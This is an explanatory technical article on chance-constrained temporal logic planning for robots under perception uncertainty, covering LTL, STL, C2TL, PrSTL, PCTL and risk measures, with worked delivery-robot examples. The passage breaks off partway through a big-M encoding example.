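# Chance-constrained temporal logic planning for autonomous systems under perception uncertainty

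## What is being planned, and why can failure not be ruled out?

Chance-constrained temporal logic planning is a group of methods for computing how a robot or vehicle should move when its task involves ordered steps, deadlines and prohibitions, and when it relies entirely on noisy sensors for information about its surroundings. These methods state the task exactly in temporal logic, a branch of formal logic with operators for time. A chance constraint caps the probability that the movement violates a condition. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed chance constraints in operations research in the late 1950s. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977, when he proposed it for reasoning about programs. Robotics researchers began to combine the two in the 2010s.

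Such a method outputs a plan, which consists of control inputs for a number of future time steps and the trajectory (positions, speeds, headings) that those inputs should produce. The specification is the formula that separates correct trajectories from incorrect ones. With perfect sensors and motors, a planner could check whether any trajectory satisfies the specification, but because real ones are imperfect, it can only get a probability that the specification will be satisfied.

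### From sensors to motion

Most autonomous vehicles have roughly the same chain of components, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes for a car. Satellite positioning, inertial sensors, wheel odometry, lidar, radar and cameras supply measurements. A perception and localisation subsystem uses them to place the vehicle on a map and to detect and track the objects around it. Planning then happens at several levels. A mission planner picks the route, a behavioural planner makes local decisions such as whether to stay in lane, and a trajectory planner computes the path. A controller then sends the brake, throttle and steering commands that keep the vehicle on that path.

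Perception gives the planner a belief, which is the probability distribution over the state of the robot and its surroundings, given the measurements so far. The planner uses a distribution rather than a single best guess because sensor data are often insufficient to infer the surroundings exactly (Jha, Raman and colleagues, 2018, *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*), and the surroundings may change in the meantime. One of the paper's examples is simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a vehicle builds a map while working out its own place in it. Engineers often assume Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in both the vehicle's estimated position and the coordinates of the things on the map. A Kalman filter or a similar algorithm updates the belief as new measurements arrive.

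Some failures in this chain do not come from noise. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle whose planner produced a sharp turn while it was merging into traffic opposite a concrete barrier. The steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the hardware, so the vehicle drifted off the path and towards the barrier. A safety system then braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component was reasonable on its own, and the engineers traced the behaviour to an unlucky choice of parameters. A probability computed from sensor noise would not have included this failure. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that guarantees from formal methods apply to the model and not to the actual system.

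### Three sources of uncertainty

In the model, error can come from three sources. Perception error concerns the present, as when the robot has only a noisy measurement of a wall's definite position. Prediction error concerns what others will do next, since even a pedestrian whom the sensors locate perfectly may stop, turn or run. Disturbances such as wind, water currents or a slippery floor cause the robot to deviate from the course its motors would otherwise produce.

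These are treated separately because they develop differently over time. Jha and colleagues observe that perception uncertainty affects only the estimate of the current state, whereas a noisy prediction model adds uncertainty about how the world will evolve. Predicting a static wall's position twenty steps ahead is no harder than estimating it now, but disturbances accumulate. For linear motion with Gaussian noise, *Probabilistic Feasibility for Nonlinear Systems with Non-Gaussian Uncertainty using RRT* (Luders and How, 2011) gives the standard update, in which each step carries the old spread forward and adds the new noise. Suppose a robot on a line picks up an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m at every step. After 20 steps without a position fix, the standard deviation of its position is 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22 m.

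Papers classify the sources of uncertainty differently. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (2023) has two classes, uncertainty about obstacles and uncertainty about the robot's own state, and so groups sensor noise with prediction error. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, list uncertain localisation, modelling errors and disturbances. Luders and How assign separate distributions to the robot's starting position, its motion and the placement of each obstacle, but take the obstacles' shape and orientation as known. A planner built this way allows for a box that stands 20 cm further left, but not for one that is 20 cm wider.

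### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A run of the robot becomes a sequence of moments, each with the list of statements true at that moment, and an LTL formula is true or false of the whole sequence. Besides the ordinary connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and implies (⇒), the logic has operators for time:

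- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next moment.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later moment.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later moment.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before it.

Temporal operators can be nested to express more requirements. GF φ means that φ comes true again and again, as in a patrol, and G(φ ⇒ F ψ) means that every request φ eventually gets a response ψ.

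Take an everyday instruction: fetch the parcel before going to the office, and stay out of the closet. In LTL it reads

(¬office U parcel) ∧ F office ∧ G ¬closet

where "parcel" is the statement that the robot has the parcel. The middle part looks redundant but does real work. Without it, a robot that picked up the parcel and then stood still for ever would satisfy the formula.

The order of the symbols matters just as much. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a patrol robot that must avoid an epoxy floor and writes the ban as ¬G epoxy. By the definitions above, this formula requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some moment. The ban should be written G ¬epoxy, which requires the robot to be off the epoxy at every moment. If specialists can make this mistake in a textbook example, a user's specification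 is worth checking before anyone proves anything about it. The "next" operator, X, is also easy to misread. In one common construction, which the survey uses, a new moment begins only when some statement changes its truth value, so X room means that the meeting room is the next region the robot enters, however long the trip takes.

LTL has no clock and no ruler. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds both. Its building blocks are predicates, conditions on a single moment of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus half a metre. Each temporal operator carries a time interval, counted from the moment of evaluation: F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some time between a and b, and G[a,b] φ that it holds throughout. "Start charging within half an hour, stay on the charger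 for ten minutes, and keep half a metre away from people all the while" becomes

F[0, 30 min] G[0, 10 min] (0.1 − d_charger ≥ 0) ∧ G[0, 40 min] (d_person − 0.5 ≥ 0)

if being on the charger means being within 0.1 m of it, and d stands for a distance in metres.

A specification can be impossible to meet even without noise. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take two rules from Singapore's official driving handbooks: drivers should leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and they must not cross a double white line. A car that has to pass a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane cannot obey both. No sensor can resolve this conflict, so the designer has to decide which rule the car may break.

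### Robustness: by how much a trajectory passes

A yes-or-no answer to whether a trajectory satisfies an STL formula does not distinguish a robot that clears a wall by a millimetre from one that clears it by a metre. STL therefore also defines a numerical measure, the robustness ρ, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The size of ρ shows by how much. Planners compute ρ from the inside of the formula outwards, starting with single predicates, where ρ is the value of μ, and then applying a fixed rule for each connective.

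| Formula | In words | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | always φ | minimum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | eventually φ | maximum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | φ until ψ | maximum, over times t in the interval, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t and the lowest ρ(φ) before t |

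"And" and "always" take a minimum because the weakest part decides, "or" and "eventually" a maximum because one good part is enough.

If a trajectory satisfies a formula with robustness r, then so does any other trajectory whose predicate values differ from the original ones by less than r at every moment. Donzé and Maler (2010) restate this theorem from earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. It guarantees satisfaction when errors in the predicate values are bounded below r, but it does not cover errors in timing. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive before a deadline and that all reach the same peak: one stays positive for most of the interval, another spikes briefly, and the last only just beats the deadline. All three have the same robustness, yet a slight delay would make the last one violate the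 formula. They therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time without changing whether the formula is satisfied.

### Beliefs, quantiles and chance constraints

Robustness does not include probabilities. To include them, a planner needs the belief in a form it can calculate with, usually a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian belief about one quantity has two parameters, the mean μ (the best estimate, not the predicate function above) and the standard deviation σ (the typical size of the error). About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. For several quantities, a covariance matrix replaces σ and also records which errors tend to occur together.

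The p-quantile of a distribution is the value below which the quantity falls with probability p. For a Gaussian, the 1% quantile lies at μ − 2.33σ. Quantiles can turn a statement about probability into one about distance.

A chance constraint has the form

Pr(condition holds) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ, the risk level, is the largest failure probability that the user permits. The condition may be a single predicate at a single moment, as in C2TL, the logic that Jha and colleagues propose, or it may be an entire mission.

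A mission consists of many conditions, and the probability that at least one of them fails is often hard to compute exactly. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, caps this probability at the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Suppose a robot passes ten doorways and clips each one with probability 0.001. The bound is 0.01. If the ten events are independent, the true probability is 0.00996, so the bound is nearly exact. If one miscalibrated sensor causes all ten, so that the robot clips either every doorway or none, the true probability is 0.001 and the bound is ten times too high. The sum is exact only when the events are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen in the same run. The bound is useful in planning because it holds however the events depend on each other, and planners rarely know that dependence.

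### A delivery robot and a wall

A very small example is enough to show how these pieces fit together. A delivery robot moves along a straight line towards a static wall. The belief about the wall's position W is Gaussian, with mean 5.0 m and standard deviation 0.2 m. Within 20 time steps the robot must reach a loading bay that begins at 4.4 m, and it must never touch the wall. It has exact information about its own position x, nothing disturbs its motion and nobody else is around, so perception is the only source of uncertainty. The risk level δ is 0.01. With T = 20 steps, the specification is

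G[0,T] (W − x > 0) ∧ F[0,T] (x − 4.4 ≥ 0)

Because the wall does not move, whether the robot touches it depends only on the furthest point the robot reaches. The table lists four choices of that point. For each, it gives the robustness of the whole formula if the wall is exactly where estimated, and the probability, under the belief about the wall's position, that the robot touches the wall.

| Furthest point | Robustness if W = 5.0 m | Probability of touching the wall |
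|---|---|---|
| 4.4 m | 0 m | 0.13% |
| 4.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.62% |
| 4.6 m | 0.2 m | 2.3% |
| 4.7 m | 0.3 m | 6.7% |

A planner that treated the estimated wall position as exact and maximised robustness would choose 4.7 m, midway between the edge of the bay and the expected wall. The robot would then touch the wall in about one run in fifteen, more than six times the permitted risk. Robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so it treats 30 cm of clearance from the wall and 30 cm of depth into the bay as equal, although only the wall's position is uncertain. The chance constraint accounts for this uncertainty by limiting the robot's advance to the 1% quantile of the belief about the wall's position, which is 5.0 − 2.33 × 0.2, or about 4.53 m. Every acceptable plan therefore ends in the strip, about 13 cm deep, between the edge of the bay and this limit.

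### Why the permitted risk cannot be zero

Under a Gaussian belief, no plan can achieve δ = 0, because the bell curve never reaches zero. Wherever the robot stops, there is some probability that the wall is nearer. At 4.4 m, the minimum the task allows, that probability is 0.13%. Even if the robot made no delivery and stayed at 0 m, 25 standard deviations from the estimate, the probability would be about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. Jha and colleagues make the more general point that a vehicle with a probabilistic obstacle detector cannot satisfy "avoid all obstacles" deterministically. Luders and How likewise start from the observation that, with enough uncertainty, a path with guaranteed safety may not exist.

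Real measurement errors surely have some limit, even though the Gaussian tail has none. The alternative is therefore to bound the error and require a plan that works for every error within the bound. Planning research handled uncertainty in this set-bounded way before the probabilistic approach of Blackmore and colleagues. It gives a firm guarantee, but someone has to choose the bound, and in the example that choice decides whether a plan exists. If the error is at most 0.5 m, the wall is at least 4.5 m away and the robot can deliver. If the bound is 0.6 m or more, the wall might stand at the very edge of the bay or in front of it, so no plan exists. Even with the smaller bound, some risk remains, because the Gaussian belief gives a 0.62% probability that the wall is nearer than 4.5 m. The set-bounded analysis leaves out this possibility without quantifying it.

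Tumova and colleagues report the same dilemma for an underwater vehicle in ocean currents. Overestimating the possible disturbances can make every motion plan infeasible, while underestimating them might lead to catastrophic failure. They therefore compute the largest set of disturbances that the vehicle can withstand while still completing its task, and the operator compares that set with the conditions at sea before deciding whether to launch. This is sensible where a human can make the comparison, but it leaves the operator to judge how likely the disturbances are.

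Jha and colleagues find a version of the problem in the traditional way of connecting perception to control. The perception software discards events below some probability threshold and passes the rest to the controller as merely possible, without their probabilities. The controller must then guard against an event with a 5% probability exactly as it guards against one with a 60% probability, and it has no protection against the discarded events. Jha and colleagues argue that this makes behaviour overly conservative while giving no clear guarantee for the system as a whole. A chance constraint instead keeps the probabilities in the calculation until the planner chooses a trajectory.

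Testing cannot establish zero risk either. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure probability of about 3/n after n runs without a failure, a result known as the rule of three. The delivery robot would need about 300 clean runs to support the claim that it touches the wall at most once in a hundred, and about three million for a target of one in a million. The runs must also be independent and take place under conditions like those of later use. Three hundred deliveries to the same wall that all rely on one measurement taken in the morning are much weaker evidence than 300 independent runs, because a single error in that measurement affects them all.

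## What does the probability in a specification refer to?

The requirement that a robot keep clear of a wall "with 99% probability" has at least two meanings. It may mean that the robot is clear with probability 99% at each moment, or that 99% of complete runs pass without any contact. For the delivery robot, with its position x, the wall's position W and the risk level δ, the two versions are

G[0,T] (Pr(W − x > 0) ≥ 1 − δ)

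Pr(G[0,T] (W − x > 0)) ≥ 1 − δ

A predicate-level guarantee differs from a mission-level guarantee only in placing "always" outside the probability rather than inside it. Ordinary English does not make this distinction clear. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) translates the requirement that x be positive with at least 95% probability into a predicate-level formula, although the English fits a mission-level guarantee just as well. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that their logic can require the risk from an obstacle to be small at every moment but cannot bound the risk over the whole run.

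Computer scientists also use a third reading, in which the probability covers everything that may still happen from the state the system has reached.

### C2TL: chance constraints as predicates

Jha and colleagues give two reasons for building C2TL on the first reading. First, the temporal part of a task, such as visiting places in a certain order, is usually not uncertain, because the user sets it. Second, perception gathers information about a particular instant, so its errors belong in the conditions that the planner checks at that instant, not in the operators "always" or "until".

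The smallest unit of the language is a linear predicate, aᵀx + b ≤ 0 (or < 0), where x contains the state and control variables and the coefficients a and b describe a boundary. Such a predicate is true on one side of a straight line or plane. Jha and colleagues chose this form because perception software often learns boundaries of this kind, and because several of them together can enclose an obstacle. Boolean combinations of linear predicates form the deterministic predicates, φdet. Full C2TL formulas then follow the grammar

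φcc ::= [Pr(φdet) ≥ 1 − δ] | ¬φcc | ∼φcc | φcc ∧ φcc | φcc ∨ φcc | φcc U[a,b] φcc

in which the vertical bars separate alternatives. A formula is therefore either a single chance constraint or something built from chance constraints with two kinds of negation, "and", "or" and "until". "Eventually" and "always" follow from "until", as in STL.

The random quantities here are the coefficients, while the state x comes from the plan. For the delivery robot's wall, the linear predicate is x − W < 0, so a = 1 and b = −W, and only b is uncertain. To evaluate a chance constraint at time t, the planner inserts the planned state and computes

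Pr(φdet) = ∫ p(c) dc

where c = (a, b), p is the probability density that perception supplies, and the integral runs over all coefficient values that make φdet true at that state. If the result is at least 1 − δ, the chance constraint is true at time t, and otherwise it is false. The rest is ordinary temporal logic, since "until" and the other operators receive plain true-or-false values. This is also what makes C2TL fairly easy to hand to a solver.

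One of the paper's sample specifications does not work as it stands. To say that a vehicle must reach its destination in time, Jha and colleagues write

F[0,tmax] (Pr(x = xdest) ≥ 1 − δ)

If the belief about the destination is continuous, as a Gaussian is, the probability that the destination coincides exactly with any given point is zero, so no plan can satisfy the formula for any δ below 1. The specification therefore needs a goal region. On a line, the condition becomes Pr(−r ≤ x − xdest ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ, which joins two linear predicates with "and" and so fits the grammar. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m and δ = 0.01, the tolerance r must be at least 2.58 × 0.2, or about 0.52 m, even if the robot stops exactly at the best estimate. A tighter tolerance at this δ requires better measurements.

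### Two kinds of "not"

Suppose φcc says that the path is clear with probability at least 1 − δ. C2TL offers two ways to negate it:

- Logical negation, ¬φcc, means Pr(clear) < 1 − δ. The robot is not sure enough that the path is clear.
- Probabilistic negation, ∼φcc, means Pr(not clear) ≥ 1 − δ. The robot is sure enough that the path is blocked.

The choice of negation matters in a rule such as "if the path is not clear, stop". With δ = 0.01 and a 60% probability that the path is clear, logical negation makes the robot stop and probabilistic negation lets it drive on.

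For large δ, a formula and its probabilistic negation can both hold. Jha and colleagues give the example δ = 0.8, where φcc requires only Pr(x > 0) ≥ 0.2 and ∼φcc requires only Pr(x ≤ 0) ≥ 0.2. Any value of Pr(x > 0) from 0.2 to 0.8 satisfies both. Their first theorem shows that ∼φcc implies ¬φcc if δ < 0.5, so the two cannot both hold at the small risk levels that matter in practice.

For the proof, assume ∼φcc, so that Pr(¬φdet) ≥ 1 − δ. Pr(φdet) and Pr(¬φdet) sum to 1, so Pr(φdet) ≤ δ. If δ < 0.5, then δ < 1 − δ, so Pr(φdet) < 1 − δ, which is the definition of ¬φcc. If δ > 0.5, ¬φcc instead implies ∼φcc, because Pr(φdet) < 1 − δ gives Pr(¬φdet) > δ > 1 − δ.

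The converse of the theorem is false. At δ = 0.01, any probability of a clear path strictly between 1% and 99% makes both φcc and ∼φcc false, so the specification's writer still has to decide what the robot should do in that range. In *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, Sadigh and Kapoor (2015) propose a closely related logic, Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (PrSTL), which has only the probabilistic kind of negation. They warn that a signal may satisfy both a formula and its negation, or violate both.

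### From single moments to a whole mission

Suppose a plan has 50 time steps and the robot is safe with probability exactly 99% at each one. The plan satisfies the predicate-level formula "always, safe with probability at least 99%", but how often a complete run fails depends on how the errors at different steps relate to each other.

| Relation between the errors | Probability of at least one failure |
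|---|---|
| They coincide fully | 1% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% |
| No two occur in the same run | 50% |

The last figure is the union bound, 50 × 0.01, and it is the strongest guarantee that follows from the predicate-level formula alone. It also depends on how finely the planner divides time. If the planner checks the same motion at 100 moments, still requiring 99% probability at each, the union bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

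The delivery robot makes a single estimate of a static wall, so it belongs in the first row, and a 1% bound at its furthest point is a 1% bound for the mission. A car that separately detects and passes 50 pedestrians is closer to the second row. This difference weakens the premise behind C2TL. Even if perception concerns one instant, the planner uses the resulting estimate for many later moments, so a single error affects all of them. The chance constraints in C2TL apply to each moment separately and do not represent this shared error, so a C2TL formula of this kind does not distinguish the delivery robot from the car.

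With "or", the error goes in the opposite direction, because "A or B" can be likely when neither A nor B is likely on its own. Suppose a thin pole stands either two metres to the left of a robot or two metres to its right, with equal probability. The robot is certainly not touching the pole, but neither "the pole is on the left" nor "the pole is on the right" has a probability above 50%. A planner that requires one of the two to be likely will therefore reject a safe position. C2TL can avoid the problem for conditions at a single moment, because its grammar allows "or" inside the probability, and Jha and colleagues write their obstacle constraint this way. In PrSTL as Sadigh and Kapoor define it, each predicate has its own probability and "or" stands outside those probabilities.

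"Eventually" is an "or" over time, and C2TL has no such workaround for it. Suppose a robot needs a lift that has an independent 60% chance of being present at each of two moments. The probability that the lift is present at least once is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If the required probability is 80%, the mission-level formula Pr(F lift) ≥ 0.8 is true, but the predicate-level formula F(Pr(lift) ≥ 0.8) is false. Predicate-level bounds are thus too lenient for "and" and "always", and too strict for "or" and "eventually". Most tasks combine a prohibition with a goal, so in general neither kind of guarantee implies the other.

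### Why researchers choose one level or the other

Sadigh and Kapoor put the probability in the predicates because their safety conditions depend on what a machine-learning classifier infers from sensor data. The classifier estimates where, for example, a ceiling is, and returns a distribution over possible boundaries, so the condition itself is uncertain and changes as new data arrive. They object that earlier work treated uncertainty as noise in the robot's motion, which gave no clear account of errors in sensing and classification.

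Lindemann and colleagues defend probability bounds on single predicates as more tractable. They concede that a bound on the whole run may be more general, but their robot moves in continuous time, and bounds on single predicates let them replace the stochastic problem with a deterministic one.

Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) raise a more principled objection in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*. They argue that it is ill-posed to ask whether a stochastic system satisfies a formula, because the truth of each predicate is random. They instead define each predicate as true when the risk of violating it is small. They are right that the question has no yes-or-no answer, but each run either satisfies the formula or does not, and the probability that a run satisfies it is well defined.

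Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, use this probability. The robustness of a random run is a random number, and they require it to be positive with probability at least 1 − δ. They apply the method to heating and ventilation control in a building, where random disturbances accumulate from step to step, so it is natural to judge the complete run. Because the exact mission-level constraint is hard to compute, they too end up with constraints on single predicates. For a formula "φ and ψ", they let each half fail with probability at most δ/2, so by the union bound the whole formula fails with probability at most δ. The predicate-level constraints here are tighter than δ and serve only to secure the mission-level bound.

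Later work kept this goal. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires control inputs that satisfy the whole STL formula with probability at least 1 − δ when the formula also refers to other agents. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) obtains the same kind of guarantee by shrinking the region where each predicate holds by enough to absorb random deviations from the planned path. The mission-level probability is the relevant one for knowing how often a robot will hit something. A predicate-level probability can replace it only with an argument about how the errors depend on each other.

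### Probabilities over branching futures

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson developed probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in the early 1990s to describe systems with soft deadlines. It applies to Markov chains, models in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The possible futures from each state form a tree. The formula P≥p[ψ] is true in a state if the futures that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p.

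Because P≥p[ψ] is true or false in each state, it can appear inside a larger formula. For instance, "after every request, the probability of service within two time units is at least 98%" becomes

P≥1[G (request ⇒ P≥0.98[F≤2 service])]

The inner probability is evaluated anew whenever a request occurs, so it describes how likely later events are once the system is in that situation, however unlikely the situation was at the outset.

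This lets PCTL express a requirement that a single mission-level bound cannot. Suppose that 1% of a robot's runs lead into a narrow corridor, that half of those runs end in a collision, and that all other runs are safe. The mission fails with probability 0.5%, which is within a risk level of 1%, but a robot in the corridor has a 50% probability of collision. The PCTL formula P≥1[G P≥0.99[G safe]] rejects this plan because it requires at least a 99% probability of staying safe from every state that the robot may reach. Which requirement is better depends on whether the user cares only about the average over all runs or also about the people in the corridor.

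PCTL suits motion uncertainty better than perception uncertainty. Yoo and Belta (2015) note in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* that robotics applications of PCTL assume that the robot knows exactly where it is after each move, and that the regions in the task are static and known in advance. Models with hidden states drop the first assumption, but they require heavy computation to solve. Jha and colleagues keep their temporal operators free of probabilities to make planning efficient.

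Yoo and Belta therefore define a logic over beliefs. Its probability operator can enclose "and", "always" and "eventually", so it can bound the probability of a whole task. Ordinary temporal operators can also enclose the probability operator. In one of their examples, a drone searches for two suspects and, once it has located the first with certainty, must find the second within a set time. They also call their logic PrSTL, so two different logics from 2015 share the name, and a "PrSTL guarantee" may apply to individual predicates or to a whole task.

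Yoo and Belta's version calculates the probability of a whole task as if its parts were independent, which is a strong assumption. It multiplies the probabilities of φ and ψ to get the probability of "φ and ψ", and it treats "always" and "eventually" in the same way. In their worked table, a target is visible at five successive moments with probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the task requires a sighting in each of two overlapping four-moment windows. The product rule gives 0.964. But the windows share three moments, so the correct value is 0.969 even if sightings at different moments are independent. This error is small and understates the probability, which is the safe direction, but other errors are large and overstate it. If a parked car stands in a certain bay with probability 60% and does not move, the probability that it is there at one or more of four moments is still 60%,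 whereas the product rule gives 97%.

### Risk measures: counting how bad the failures are

None of the readings so far accounts for how serious a failure is. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the probability with a risk measure, a function that turns a whole distribution of losses into one number. If a predicate requires α(x) ≥ 0, the loss is −α(x), which is positive when the predicate fails. The risk of violating "φ and ψ" is the larger of the two risks, and the risk of violating "φ or ψ" is the smaller. "Always" and "eventually" take the maximum and minimum over time. A risk bound δ on the whole formula therefore becomes the same bound on each predicate, so this risk STL is another predicate-level logic.

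One common risk measure, the Value-at-Risk, is a quantile of the loss:

VaR_δ(L) = the smallest t for which Pr(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − δ

Requiring VaR_δ(L) ≤ 0 is equivalent to imposing the chance constraint Pr(L ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. For the delivery robot, the loss L is x − W, the distance by which the robot overshoots the wall. Its Value-at-Risk at δ = 0.01 is x − 4.53 m, and the constraint gives the same stopping limit as before.

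The Conditional Value-at-Risk, CVaR_δ, is the average loss in the worst share δ of cases. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) illustrates this with a portfolio's worst 5% of scenarios. CVaR_δ is never lower than the Value-at-Risk, so a plan with CVaR_δ(L) ≤ 0 also satisfies the chance constraint at the same level. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) relies on this fact.

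A choice between two routes shows the appeal of the Conditional Value-at-Risk. On either route, nothing happens in 99% of runs. In the remaining 1%, the robot scrapes a shelf on route A, at a cost of €100, and hits a forklift on route B, at a cost of €100,000. The probability of damage is 1% on both routes. At δ = 0.01, the Value-at-Risk is zero on both, but the Conditional Value-at-Risk is €100 for A and €100,000 for B. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) give an example in which the Value-at-Risk is even lower for the disastrous option. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At δ = 0.3, the Value-at-Risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second.

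The argument depends on a sensible scale of losses. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the collision probability p is below δ, the Conditional Value-at-Risk is p/δ, which is just the probability rescaled. Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, and they assume from the start that all costs are in money. STL predicates usually measure metres, so driving 20 cm into a cardboard box counts as ten times worse than driving 2 cm into a person.

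Gaussian beliefs narrow the difference further. For a single Gaussian quantity, a CVaR constraint is equivalent to a stricter chance constraint and carries no extra information about the tail. For the delivery robot, the constraint CVaR₀.₀₁ ≤ 0 moves the stopping limit from 4.53 m to 4.47 m, and an ordinary chance constraint with δ of about 0.4% would give the same limit.

Safaoui and colleagues also object that, under chance constraints, the measured risk of a combination can exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. For example, two machines might each independently cause €100 of damage with probability 0.9%. At δ = 0.01 each has a Value-at-Risk of zero, but at least one fails with probability 1.8%, so the pair has a Value-at-Risk of €100. The Conditional Value-at-Risk of a combination is never more than the sum of its parts. Here it is €90 for each machine and about €101 for the pair.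 Risk STL does not keep this advantage for whole formulas, because it takes the maximum of the predicates' risks and never measures the combined loss. If the two machines were two moments of an "always" formula, risk STL would give a risk of €90, while the true Conditional Value-at-Risk of the worse of the two losses is €100.

Majumdar and Pavone point out that, under Conditional Value-at-Risk, a plan can also be unacceptable now even though it is acceptable from every state that may come next. Suppose a fair coin decides between two situations. In the first, the cost is 9 with probability ¼ and −9 (a gain) with probability ¾, and in the second it is 0. With δ = 0.5, the Conditional Value-at-Risk is 0 in each situation, but before the toss it is 2.25. A failure probability cannot behave like this, because the probability before the toss is the average of the two after it. Majumdar and Pavone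 recommend applying a risk measure step by step through time, which removes this inconsistency, but they acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

The experimental evidence for risk STL is thin. Safaoui and colleagues simulated two vehicles that had to avoid a square obstacle and stay close together while one of them reached a goal. A controller that ignored the disturbances reached the goal in 16 of 100 runs and occasionally hit the obstacle. With risk constraints, 98 of 100 runs reached the goal and the vehicles kept their distance from the obstacle. But the risk measure was a worst-case Value-at-Risk, which is a chance constraint that must hold for every disturbance distribution with the given mean and variance. For the obstacle, with δ = 0.1, it requires a margin of three standard deviations, compared with 1.28 for a Gaussian distribution. The researchers also stopped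 increasing the margins after one second of prediction, so the later margins could be smaller than their theory requires. The comparison shows that planning for noise is far better than ignoring it, but not whether measuring the severity of failures improves on an ordinary chance constraint.

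## How is a specification with chance constraints turned into a problem a solver can handle?

An optimisation solver takes a set of variables, an objective to minimise and a list of inequalities that the variables must satisfy. A C2TL formula, with its temporal operators and probabilities, does not have that form. Jha and colleagues therefore compile it into a mixed-integer conic program, an optimisation problem with yes/no variables that becomes convex once the solver fixes their values. In a convex problem, every point on the straight line between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Solvers handle convex problems quickly and reliably.

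The robot's motion enters the program as one linear equation per time step,

xₖ₊₁ = Aₖxₖ + Bₖuₖ

where x is the state, u the control input, and the matrices A and B approximate the vehicle's dynamics near its current operating point. The inputs must lie in a convex region, which can express limits on acceleration or steering, and the cost is quadratic, as for fuel consumption. All of this is convex from the start. The equation has no noise term, so the resulting guarantee covers errors in perception but not wind or wheel slip.

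### Obstacles as half-planes

Seen from above, a box has four faces, and each face lies on a line that divides the floor into two half-planes. A point is inside the box if it is on the inner side of all four lines, and outside if it is on the outer side of at least one. If aᵢᵀx + bᵢ ≤ 0 describes the outer side of face i, "outside the box" is an "or" over the four faces, and avoiding several obstacles j is an "and" over such "or"s:

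Pr(⋀ⱼ ⋁ᵢ aᵢⱼᵀx + bᵢⱼ ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

⋀ means "and" over all obstacles, and ⋁ means "or" over all faces of one obstacle. Perception supplies a mean and a covariance for the coefficients a and b, which Jha and colleagues assume are Gaussian. Walls have the same form, and two or more convex pieces can make up an obstacle of any other shape, such as an L-shaped counter.

The free space around a box is not convex, because the point halfway between a position to its left and a position to its right may lie inside the box. A planner therefore has to choose which side to pass on.

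### Yes/no variables and the big-M device

To encode the logical and temporal operators, Jha and colleagues introduce a variable for each part φ of the formula and each time t that is 1 if φ holds at t and 0 otherwise. These variables follow the same minimum and maximum rules as robustness, except that the variable for "not φ" is 1 minus the variable for φ.

When variables can only be 0 or 1, linear inequalities can express their minimum or maximum. For example, m is the minimum of p and q exactly when m ≤ p, m ≤ q and m ≥ p + q − 1.

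The yes/no variables still have to switch conditions on the robot's position on and off. The big-M device does this by adding a large constant M to an inequality. The delivery robot must be in the loading bay, at 4.4 m or beyond, at one or more of the 21 moments from 0 to 20. With a yes/no variable zₜ for each moment and M = 10 m, this becomes

xₜ ≥ 4.4 − 10zₜ for every t

z₀ + z₁ + … + z₂₀ ≤ 20

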